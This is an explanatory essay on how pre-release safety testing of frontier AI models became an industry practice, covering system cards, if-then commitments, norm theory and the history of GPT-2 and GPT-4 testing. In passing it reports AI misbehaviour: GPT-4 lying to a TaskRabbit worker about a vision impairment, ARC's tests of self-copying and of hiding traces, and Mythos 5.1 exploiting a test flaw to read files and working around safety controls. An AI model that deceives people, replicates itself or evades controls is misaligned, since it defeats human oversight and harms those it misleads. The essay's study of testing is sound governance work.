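# Safety testing of AI models before release: how it became a norm and how easily such norms erode

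## What is safety testing before release, and what would make it a norm?

Safety testing before release, usually called pre-deployment testing in the industry, means checking a new AI model for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards before the public can use it. It matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability at the time. A small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, makes these models. Pillay reported in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (2024) that virtually all the major developers were testing their models for harmful behaviour by the end of 2024. At that time, no law required them to let outsiders test the models as well.

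Safety testing before release spread largely without laws requiring it, and some people had set out to spread it. Whether they made it a norm, and how much pressure such a norm could withstand, depends on what developers do when they test and on what a norm is.

### From a trained model to a release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. This stage is called pretraining. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses certain requests. The developer saves copies along the way, called snapshots, and testing can begin on these well before the product is finished.

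Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes the testing sequence. Staff tested several snapshots of the model, including a "helpful-only" one without the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Testers want such a version because refusals can hide an ability. A model that refuses to answer a question about viruses scores no better than one that can't answer it. The company then judged the risk based on the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots.

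A developer usually builds more protection around the model itself, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous exchanges and block them. When Anthropic released the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). After all this, the developer decides whether to launch.

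Test results can change when and how a company releases a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws in tests and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore placed the model in its highest risk category for cybersecurity. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections, and it planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities first.

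Developers use models inside the company before releasing them to the public, and this internal deployment carries its own risks. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases (fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored) in which the model worked around safety controls. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI now runs a test of the model's behaviour that can block internal use. Without such a check, a developer can test a model before public release but after its staff have started using it.

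### Three kinds of test

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. For example, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on multiple-choice questions about virology, with images. The model scored 0.58, while human experts average 0.221. Answering such questions is much less than making a virus, and Anthropic concluded from this and its other automated tests only that the model may have crossed the lower of the company's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

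Red-teaming is more open-ended. People or programs try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to work out a catastrophic scenario with the model's help and then rate that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. The spread among the chemists suggests that such results depend heavily on who does the testing.

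The meaning of "red teaming" is also unsettled. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a very similar exercise but calls it "expert probing", and keeps "red teaming" for attacks on safeguards. Two developers can therefore both say they red-teamed a model when they did different work.

A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections work. OpenAI keeps a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals and, in this case, obtain forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

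A developer needs to test both a model's abilities and its safeguards. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) measured chemistry knowledge with harmless-looking questions, then rewrote the questions as requests a would-be poisoner might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored about the same on the knowledge questions, with 70–75% of answers right, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A knowledge test alone would have missed that difference, while a refusal rate alone doesn't show how much harm follows once somebody gets past the refusals.

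### System cards and safety frameworks

Developers record all this in two kinds of document. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is published with a model and describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. It includes some unflattering material, such as an incident in which an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have accessed.

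A safety framework comes earlier and covers all of a developer's models. The developer uses it to set out which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a given threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published one by the end of 2024. For instance, a model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. If Anthropic thinks a model may have crossed that threshold, it adds classifiers, access controls and protection against theft of the model.

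These frameworks have affected how developers release models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, and that OpenAI took a similar precaution with two of its systems. Still, each developer sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its model has crossed them.

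### Habit, norm, promise, law

Even if every leading developer tests its models, that alone doesn't establish a norm, because developers may test for different reasons.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) uses tooth-brushing as its example of a shared habit. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth, but nobody does it because others do. A company that tests its models because a badly behaved chatbot loses customers has a habit in this sense, and would keep testing if every rival stopped. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. In 2023, for example, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google promised the Biden administration that they would have their models red-teamed internally and externally. A law is an explicit rule set by the state, with named duties and formal penalties. A single test can fall into more than one of these categories.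 Anthropic's system card mentions a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and for the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, so some of its testing now serves to meet legal requirements as well as its own promises.

A norm depends on what people believe about each other. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, a person follows a norm only if she holds two beliefs. The first, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation, is that enough other people follow it. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough other people think she ought to follow it and may punish her if she doesn't. How many people count as enough varies from person to person, and groups usually tolerate more rule-breaking while a norm is new.

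*Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) offers a way to tell a social norm from a moral one, which is to ask whether other people's violations excuse your own. "I didn't pay my dues because nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse, but "I killed the prisoners because the other soldiers did" is not. If AI developers can defend skipping a test by saying that a rival skipped it too, and their peers accept the defence, then testing is at most a social norm.

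Bicchieri also describes what a norm does to people's incentives, using a simple game. Put two AI developers in it, each of which can test its model or skip the tests, and rank the outcomes from best to worst for each company:

| What the companies do | Without a norm | With a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | Second-best for each | Best for each |
| One tests, the other skips | Worst for the tester, best for the skipper | Worst for the tester, third for the skipper |
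| Both skip | Third for each | Second-best for each |

Without a norm, skipping pays whatever the rival does, so both skip, although both would rather that both tested. With a norm, a company that expects its rival to test prefers to test too. But a company that expects its rival to skip still prefers to skip. The norm adds a good stable outcome and leaves the bad one in place, and expectations settle which of the two the companies end up in. (Real developers may not face the first game at all, if testing pays for itself. That is an empirical matter.)

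### How a norm spreads

Bicchieri's account explains what sustains a norm once people have adopted it. The usual starting point for explaining how they come to adopt it is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), which draws on the history of women's suffrage and the laws of war and divides the life of a norm into three stages.

In the first stage, emergence, advocates try to persuade others to adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call these advocates norm entrepreneurs and note that they nearly always work from an organisation. Their example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found the Red Cross. If AI testing is at this stage, an observer should find identifiable people arguing that developers ought to test, organisations backing them, and open dispute about whether the demand is reasonable.

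The second stage is a cascade, in which the norm spreads rapidly through imitation and peer pressure. For example, twenty states adopted women's suffrage in the eighty-odd years to 1930, all under strong pressure from campaigners at home. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years, many without such pressure, because they wanted to look legitimate, to belong, or to be well thought of. The equivalent in AI would be developers with no safety advocates of their own starting to publish system cards because their peers do, and those that lag behind facing public criticism.

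Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point between these stages at roughly a third of all states, but they add that some states matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. There are so few frontier AI developers that the one-third figure means little here. Whether each developer takes part matters much more, because one company that releases a dangerous model untested can cause the harm that testing is meant to prevent, however careful the others have been.

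At the third stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted. Engineers would test because they were taught that engineers do so, and nobody would argue about it. This stage is hard to observe because people who are indifferent to a norm don't argue about it either. *Norm internalisation revisited* (2019) questions the stage itself, because people keep contesting even widely accepted norms. The sequence is also not inevitable, since many norms never reach the tipping point.

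Finnemore and Sikkink offer one test that works throughout, which is whether people who break a norm explain themselves. The United States gave reasons for keeping land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do if it had not recognised a norm against them. Similarly, if a developer releases a model without a system card and explains why, the explanation is evidence for the norm, but it is evidence against the norm if the developer gives no explanation and nobody asks for one.

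### Five parts that can come apart

People talk about testing as a single thing. The norm that would make testing useful to anyone outside the company has five parts:

1. The developer tests the model.
2. It publishes the results.
3. It lets outsiders test, whether private organisations or government institutes.
4. It gives them enough time and access.
5. It lets the results affect the release, by delaying it, restricting it or calling it off.

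A developer can keep some parts of the norm and drop others. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house and brought in outsiders for some. OpenAI has given certain outside testers generous access, including helpful-only models and a model's written reasoning, but its contracts require them to submit their findings for approval before publishing. Outside testing therefore doesn't guarantee that the findings are published. The time outside testers get also varies between releases.

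A company can test a model without publishing the results or acting on them. In a hypothetical case, a company called Larkfield plans to release a model on Monday. The Wednesday before, its safety team gives the model a set of virology questions, and it scores higher than the average expert. The team then spends two days trying jailbreaks, and about four in ten succeed. The team reports these results in an internal memo. On Monday, Larkfield releases the model unchanged and writes in a blog post that the model "underwent extensive safety testing".

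The statement is true, and Larkfield has kept the first part of the norm. But it published no results and gave no outsiders time or access to test the model, and the memo did not change the launch date or the safeguards. A survey that covered only whether companies test would count Larkfield as compliant. Larkfield could even have kept the third part in name by lending a research group an account for the final weekend, with every safeguard switched on, and thanking the group in the post.

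A company also has the most reason to drop the other four parts, because publication invites criticism and letting results affect the release decision can delay a launch. Marius Hobbhahn, who directs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Pillay that the incentives are perverse because, for a developer, "the less issues they find, the better".

### What would count as evidence

Scholars disagree about whether anyone can make a norm on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents social norms as the unplanned result of people's interactions, much like a grammar. It cites the philosopher Ryan Muldoon's point that there is no simple way to change a norm intentionally, unlike a law, which a legislature can change. Finnemore and Sikkink hold that norms "do not appear out of thin air" and that people actively build them. The disagreement probably comes partly from the cases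 each side has in mind. Manners among millions of strangers are harder to plan than rules among a limited number of states, whose officials meet and negotiate. AI developers look more like the states, which is a reason to look for people who deliberately built a testing norm, though it doesn't prove that anyone did.

If advocates built the norm, they should have declared their aim before testing was common, and drafted policies or founded organisations to promote it. The developers they reached should have adopted testing first, perhaps using the advocates' wording. Alternatively, companies may have started testing for their own reasons. Hobbhahn expected outside testing to become a norm because a developer can cite it as proof of due diligence and so reduce its legal liability, and a practice can spread that way without advocates. The presence of advocates is therefore only weak evidence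 that they built the norm, since they may have promoted something that would have happened without them.

Bicchieri's account suggests how norms can break down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an honest community into which a large group of thieves moves. In time, people stop expecting honesty and see no reason to be honest themselves, so the norm disappears. Bicchieri also thinks of norms as default rules that people follow without much thought until the disadvantage of doing so becomes obvious. She points to repeated experiments in which players begin by cooperating and then stop abruptly.

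A fragile testing norm would behave the same way. A developer would drop one of the five parts soon after a rival did, cite the rival as its reason, and have its peers accept the excuse, or it would drop the part quietly and nobody would remark on it. If the norm were sturdier, a developer would keep testing even when it stood to lose something by doing so and a competitor had stopped, or it would restore a part it had dropped once others criticized the decision. These episodes are the best evidence of a norm's strength, because years of compliance when companies had little to lose by testing properly are weak evidence either way.

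## How did AI developers come to test models before releasing them?

Pre-release testing of AI models has two origins. Researchers who studied discrimination by software wanted developers to look for a model's errors before they harmed people, and to publish what they found. Other people, several of them at OpenAI, worried about misuse and wanted developers to consider that risk before releasing a powerful model to everyone. The document that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 drew on both.

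### Model cards and internal audits

When Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems, which were already in use, made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other groups.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) treated this as a failing across machine learning. Makers of electronic components supply datasheets that describe how a part performs under different conditions, but machine learning had no standard way to stress-test models or report the results. The group, most of whom worked at Google, proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page "model card" with each model. The card would state what the model was for, what data went into training and testing it, and how well it worked for different groups of people,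 including groups defined by combinations such as age and race. The paper included two sample cards, one for a smile detector and one for a toxic comment detector.

Model cards were intended to promote fairness and to inform people choosing a model, regulators, and anyone a model might affect. A card did not prevent a release, so a developer could report that a model worked badly for older women and release the model the same day.

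Internal audits came closer to what AI companies do now. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a team of employees check a product against the company's own stated principles during development, and that the findings could lead the company to abandon it. Employees could inspect the training data and earlier versions, while outside auditors usually arrived after launch and saw only the system's outputs. The proposal borrowed from aerospace and medicine, where engineers list the ways a design might fail, and the effects of each failure, before anything goes wrong. The paper called auditing "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", the opposite of the usual pace in AI, and warned that competing business interests can compromise safety standards.

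Model cards spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them and found that a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. A developer may therefore publish a card to attract users, whatever other developers do.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose in many styles. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said that it would not release the trained model because it was concerned that somebody would use it maliciously, to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released a much smaller version instead and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI also said it wanted to start a discussion among machine-learning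 researchers about when to publish work that others could misuse.

The phrase "responsible disclosure" comes from computer security, as *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) explains. Somebody who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker before telling the public, so the maker has time to write a fix. The comparison with GPT-2 is loose. No single company could fix the public's exposure to convincing fake text, so OpenAI had to work out what purpose a delay would serve.

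It did this partly as it went along. The plan to release the model in steps dates from May 2019, when, as MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI changed its position from withholding the model to a "staged release". The steps differed in the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model acquires in training:

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
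| May | 355 million | about a quarter |
| August | 774 million | half |
| November | 1.5 billion | all |

Between releases, OpenAI analysed the risks and benefits of each larger size, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It also gave selected research institutions the full model to study. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford survey, describes the aim of this staged release as allowing time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

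When OpenAI released the half-size version of GPT-2 in August, it said it planned to publish the full model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the smaller one could change the plan. This is an early case of a developer saying publicly that what it learned from testing might affect a release. Nothing OpenAI learned stopped the release, and it published the full model and its code in November, partly to help people build tools that detect GPT-2's writing. Other groups had published larger language models by then, so withholding GPT-2 offered little protection, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process".

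### Hype, defiance and a change of mind

A day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academics who worked on language processing had reacted largely negatively. They thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get press coverage. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) summarises a similar charge by the researcher Zachary Lipton, that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype.

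Part of the anger arose because AI researchers already expected each other to share code, data and trained models so that others could check and extend the work. OpenAI had broken this norm and so had to explain its decision, which a lab that published everything would not have had to do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but thought it had handled the release badly and objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up.

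OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how people would misuse what they released. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, looked back on the year and found that people who worked on AI policy had mostly welcomed the decision as practice, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

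Several people then tried to rebuild GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University succeeded and published their version. Conor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced on Twitter that he had also replicated the model and would release his version in defiance of OpenAI. After talking to OpenAI and other researchers, he changed his mind and kept it private.

Leahy's case shows that an appeal to shared responsibility could persuade someone to withhold a model even though he had publicly committed to releasing it and no rule stopped him. But withholding a model achieves little if even one other person disagrees, as the Brown students showed. If two students can copy a model, its developer's restraint delays access by a few months at most.

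The episode showed that a company could hold a model back for nine months and do useful work in the meantime, and OpenAI concluded that both staged release and research partnerships were worth repeating. It left open whether GPT-2 was dangerous and whether the delay prevented any harm, since nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. It also didn't produce a norm. CSET welcomed the discussion but concluded that machine-learning researchers had not agreed on firm rules for responsible publishing in 2019. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the idea was still at the emergence stage.

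### From publishing research to selling access

Discussion continued in small venues. In May 2020, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits, held two workshops on publication norms (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2020). *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, asked whether institutions should have a strong norm of discussing the ethics of a piece of work before publishing it. Researchers who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to agree.

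The Stanford survey of 2021 went further than most by recommending that outsiders audit a model during a staged release, while the developer could still change it. It warned that auditors picked by the developer might fear losing early access if they shared unflattering results, and proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who got access.

Staged release also had a practical weakness, which became obvious in 2022 when a model leaked between stages. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the model's weights (its parameters) later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. The paper says substantial research into a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

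Some developers avoided this problem by keeping the model's weights on their own computers and selling access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. The developer could then filter requests and the model's responses, and cut off customers who misused it. These companies now had to decide how to run a service rather than whether to publish research.

On 2 June 2022 three of them, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, published a joint recommendation for anyone who develops or deploys large language models. In *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), they asked developers to do the following:

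- publish rules against harmful uses such as spam and fraud, and build systems to enforce them;
- evaluate their models comprehensively, reduce bias and unsafe behaviour, and document known weaknesses;
- seek views from people of diverse backgrounds, disclose what they learn about safety and misuse, and treat the workers who review model outputs with respect.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, CSET and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models supplied statements supporting the principles. Nearly every company that would matter over the next year had now publicly associated itself with the idea that developers should evaluate their models and report weaknesses. But the commitment was slight. Google called the principles "a thoughtful step" and Microsoft welcomed "this and other efforts", but neither promised to follow them. The principles do not require developers to finish the evaluation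 before release, let outsiders carry it out, or delay a model that does badly. Percy Liang, who directed the Stanford centre, praised them as a first step and wrote that the field still needed more detailed principles and community norms.

The statement is still evidence of intent. Three competitors wrote down practices they wanted the rest of the industry to adopt and invited others to join them, almost six months before ChatGPT made language models a mass product.

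### Outside experts test GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it the same month. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which contains the model's system card, describes how more than 50 experts in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare took part. OpenAI gave them an early version with few safeguards and later versions with more, so that they could test the protections added since the previous round.

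In tests on weapons, the experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research without loss of accuracy, but the experts could not get it to design a new biochemical substance. The cybersecurity specialists found that it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It was good at drafting deceptive emails when given background on the target.

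One expert connected GPT-4 to tools for searching chemical literature, checking catalogues and planning syntheses, then used it to find purchasable compounds similar to a leukaemia drug. The expert ordered one, and it arrived at their home even though the supplier had insisted on a university or laboratory address. The chemical was harmless, but the same procedure might work for a dangerous one, which would have been hard to discover by asking the model exam questions.

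OpenAI used the findings to retrain the model and add protections. GPT-4 responded to 82% fewer requests for forbidden content than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Jailbreaks still worked, and the system card includes examples. OpenAI had picked the testers itself, without a neutral board of the kind proposed in the Stanford survey. It admitted that its choice had shaped the results, because the testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries and the selection probably favoured the risks that already concerned academics and AI companies.

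It is less clear that any finding could have stopped the launch of GPT-4. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before releasing the model on 14 March 2023. By then, ChatGPT had prompted Google and Microsoft to rush out products of their own. Because OpenAI feared a race between developers in which safety standards fell, it had also hired forecasters to predict how the release would affect competition. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that danger. OpenAI published their advice in the system card but did not wait. It also listed most of the outside testers by name and noted that taking part did not mean they endorsed its release plans.

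### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

One outside tester, the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and obtain the money and computing power to keep running without a person in charge. Beth Barnes, who led the team, explained why in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview published in June 2023. She said that the damage from most technologies is limited because a human has to decide to use them, but that this limit doesn't apply to a system that can pay for its own servers and pursue goals without anyone's involvement.

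ARC built a simple program around the model that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The team then considered whether this program, running on a rented server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. Asking the model to do all of this at once would have revealed little, so the testers picked out the steps they expected to be hardest. These included:

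- running a phishing attack, which tricks a person into giving up a password or similar, against a particular target;
- installing an open-source language model on a new server;
- hiding its traces on the server it was using;
- getting people to do small jobs through TaskRabbit, a website for hiring them.

For each task, they described the goal and the available tools, then let the model try. When it failed, they asked whether slightly different tools would have let it succeed, provided them, and tried again.

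The testers also helped GPT-4 by hand. It had no good way to use the internet, so a person acted as its browser, clicking and describing pages as the model instructed. Sometimes a tester had the model generate several options and chose the most promising, or corrected a made-up fact so that the attempt could continue. OpenAI had not given ARC the ability to fine-tune GPT-4, which means training it further on examples of a particular task, so the testers corrected the errors they thought fine-tuning would remove and watched for deeper ones.

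A model that fails a task even with a person fixing its mistakes is unlikely to manage it alone, but success with such help is weaker evidence of what the model can do by itself. In the test's most famous episode, GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. GPT-4 could produce a useful lie, but the episode is poor evidence that it could have done the rest of the task unaided.

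Overall, ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources. Barnes gave phishing as an example. The model had information about what such an attack involved but did the steps in the wrong order, sending out a link before building the website it led to. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own.

The "probably" was necessary because ARC never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Weakness in both areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI stated in the system card that ARC would need to test the final model, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could judge the risk reliably, but it launched the model without those tests. On the available evidence, the launch was probably safe because GPT-4 had fallen so far short in testing,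 rather than because the testing was thorough.

### Why the system card set a precedent

OpenAI chose to publish the results of these tests with the model, which gave other developers a concrete example to copy and outsiders something specific to ask for. Before March 2023, critics who wanted a company to test for dangerous abilities had to argue from principle. Afterwards they could cite a named outside organisation, a list of tasks, a result and an account of what the test had missed, all published by the maker of the best-known AI product.

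The document also used the fairness researchers' format for a new purpose. OpenAI credited model cards and earlier system cards as its inspiration, and it did cover bias. But it added the spread of weapons, cyberattacks and the possibility of a model acting on its own, none of which Mitchell and colleagues had been writing about. It also disclosed less about training. A model card was supposed to describe the training data where possible, but OpenAI said little more about GPT-4's data than that it was partly public and partly licensed, and that some erotic text had been filtered out. It withheld the model's size and the computing power used to train it, citing competition as well as safety. A developer that followed OpenAI's example would report its tests in detail but disclose very little about how it trained the model.

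OpenAI wanted other developers to copy it. It ended the system card with steps that it encouraged them to adopt, including safety assessments that look for dangerous new abilities before they become obvious. It also wrote that above some "safety critical threshold" a developer should have to show that its model is safe enough, though it did not say where the threshold lay. In 2019, 2022 and 2023, OpenAI said it wanted to change how other developers behaved, which is what we would expect if the norm was built deliberately. But the behaviour it encouraged shifted over those years, from withholding research to running a responsible service to testing for catastrophic risks, so it would be a mistake to treat these statements as a single plan.

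GPT-4's release had the first three of the norm's five parts in recognisable form: OpenAI tested the model, published results and gave outsiders access. That access was partial, and the results shaped the safeguards, but the launch did not depend on them. ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, held that when an AI system carries a significant risk of global catastrophe, the decision to release it "can't lie only with the company that creates it". OpenAI alone had decided to release GPT-4. In a talk the same year, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes argued for evaluations as a way to reduce the risk of global catastrophe.

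## Who set out to make testing expected of every developer, and how?

Early in 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, Beth Barnes described a plan to make safety tests compulsory. Advocates would write good standards for testing AI systems before governments took much interest, and some friendly developers would adopt them. Once the standards were in use, the advocates would ask governments to make them mandatory. Barnes expected officials to welcome this because others would have already done the tedious work.

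This is a very clear statement of intent, but it doesn't show that the plan worked, because the companies, the White House and the British government all had their own reasons for wanting models tested.

### Why would a company agree?

Barnes was speaking at a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and assumed the audience already knew the case for worrying about an AI catastrophe. The talk covered how one might happen and what would make developers accept a check on it.

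Barnes thought a developer would probably release a catastrophic system for one of two reasons. Its staff might wrongly believe the system was safe, or they might know it was risky and release it anyway because they expected a rival to do something just as dangerous. A reliable test would correct the mistaken belief. It could also ease the pressure from rivals, provided it was concrete enough for developers to agree in advance on what to do if a model reached a dangerous level. In Bicchieri's terms, the agreement would lead each company to expect the others to hold back too.

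Barnes gave several reasons why companies might sign:

- A promise that applies only when a model is truly dangerous costs a reasonable developer very little. What puts companies off is poor measurement and distrust of auditors, so better tests should make them more willing.
- People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if a particular warning sign appears. Those who don't expect to see the sign give up nothing by agreeing.
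- Regulation already has large effects on other industries, such as nuclear energy and gene editing.
- The danger would become harder to dismiss as models improved.

Barnes was not worried about the cost of the tests, because a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model could reasonably spend a few percent of that checking it. A bigger problem was that the tests relied on human judgement, so an auditor who liked a company might go easy on it. Even if everything went well, Barnes hoped to delay the most dangerous systems by only about a year.

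Barnes's team, then called ARC Evals, was already working with Anthropic and OpenAI. On its early website, the team suggested that it might propose voluntary standards and certify companies that met them. For instance, a model that could copy itself might need close monitoring and strong protection against theft. The team said it was not yet sure it would set standards at all.

### Karnofsky and if-then commitments

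Holden Karnofsky, one of the team's advisers, had co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and overseen billions of dollars of its grants. He was also married to the president of Anthropic, and he pointed out this conflict of interest himself. In July 2023 he argued for what he called standards and monitoring in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*.

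Karnofsky wanted tests for whether a model was dangerous, and a framework under which developers would not release dangerous models or train bigger ones. The framework could be legal, self-regulatory or just an informal norm. His main argument was that if AI companies had to pass good safety tests, they would have a strong commercial reason to make their models safe, instead of relying on the goodwill of their staff. Large drug companies, for example, have become very good at running clinical trials and documenting safety because they cannot sell a drug in the United States without satisfying the regulator.

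Wiblin asked what would happen if a company such as Meta, which seemed less worried than the others, refused to join. Karnofsky answered that a few leading developers would be enough to start with, because peer pressure could bring in more. In farm animal campaigns, he said, companies found it hard to keep refusing once a few competitors had agreed. To deal with the remaining holdouts, a standard could let a developer go ahead if it showed that somebody else was about to build something equally dangerous. Wiblin objected that the most reckless company could then lead everyone else to go ahead too. Karnofsky agreed that this was a real concern but didn't see a better alternative. He thought that even if the leading developers dropped the standard after a few years, they would have had better incentives in the meantime.

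He had also concluded that nobody knew enough to write a detailed standard. A model's abilities depend on its prompts, the tools connected to it and any further training, so it is hard to say when a developer has built something new enough to need retesting. He suggested asking companies to write their own proposals first. They more or less did, which helps explain why each developer now sets its own thresholds.

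The proposals took the form of if-then commitments. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky defines these as promises that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay release or further development until certain protections are in place. His example is a model that could advise someone with no relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and would have to store it where terrorists were highly unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that couldn't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

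Developers test to find out whether the "if" has happened. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would be to ask novices to build a real weapon. Developers therefore use easier tests, such as exam questions about biology, and are reassured if the model fails. A pass is harder to interpret, so Karnofsky recommended leaving a margin and adding protections when a model got close to the threshold.

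An if-then commitment turns Barnes's point about disagreement into a policy. People who expect dangerous models next year can sign the same document as people who never expect them. But for the same reason, a company's signature is very weak evidence of what it will do once the condition is met.

Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that he had so far worked mostly in private, for instance by encouraging companies to adopt safety commitments. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written when Anthropic loosened its policy, described how he had worked with METR in 2023 to "develop and pitch" the idea. He had reasoned that a company that said publicly what it would take to be safe would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of falling short, and that governments could more easily require a precaution if several companies had already adopted it. He had hoped company practices would become a floor for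 regulation if politicians were willing to act, and expected that they might be the best anyone could get if not. He wrote that a voluntary pause in AI development was never one of the main goals, although many people had assumed it was.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic had its own version of the peer-pressure argument. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build safer systems, with a "race to the bottom", in which they compete to release products as fast as possible whatever the risks. The idea is that when one company adopts a costly precaution and publishes it, customers, employees and officials ask its rivals why they haven't done the same.

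Anthropic (2026) says it hoped that its own safety policy would lead others to write similar ones, and that these would become voluntary industry standards or inform laws. This is the sequence Barnes had described, with Anthropic as the friendly developer.

The argument also suits Anthropic, because it gives a company that fears powerful AI a reason to build it. A developer can only lead a race to the top if its models are good enough for rivals to care what it does. The blogger Philipp Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, points out that Anthropic began as a lab that would raise its rivals' standards and within five years was among the most aggressive in scaling up its models. Anthropic's promotion of testing may be sincere, but it can't count as disinterested in the way that a non-profit's might.

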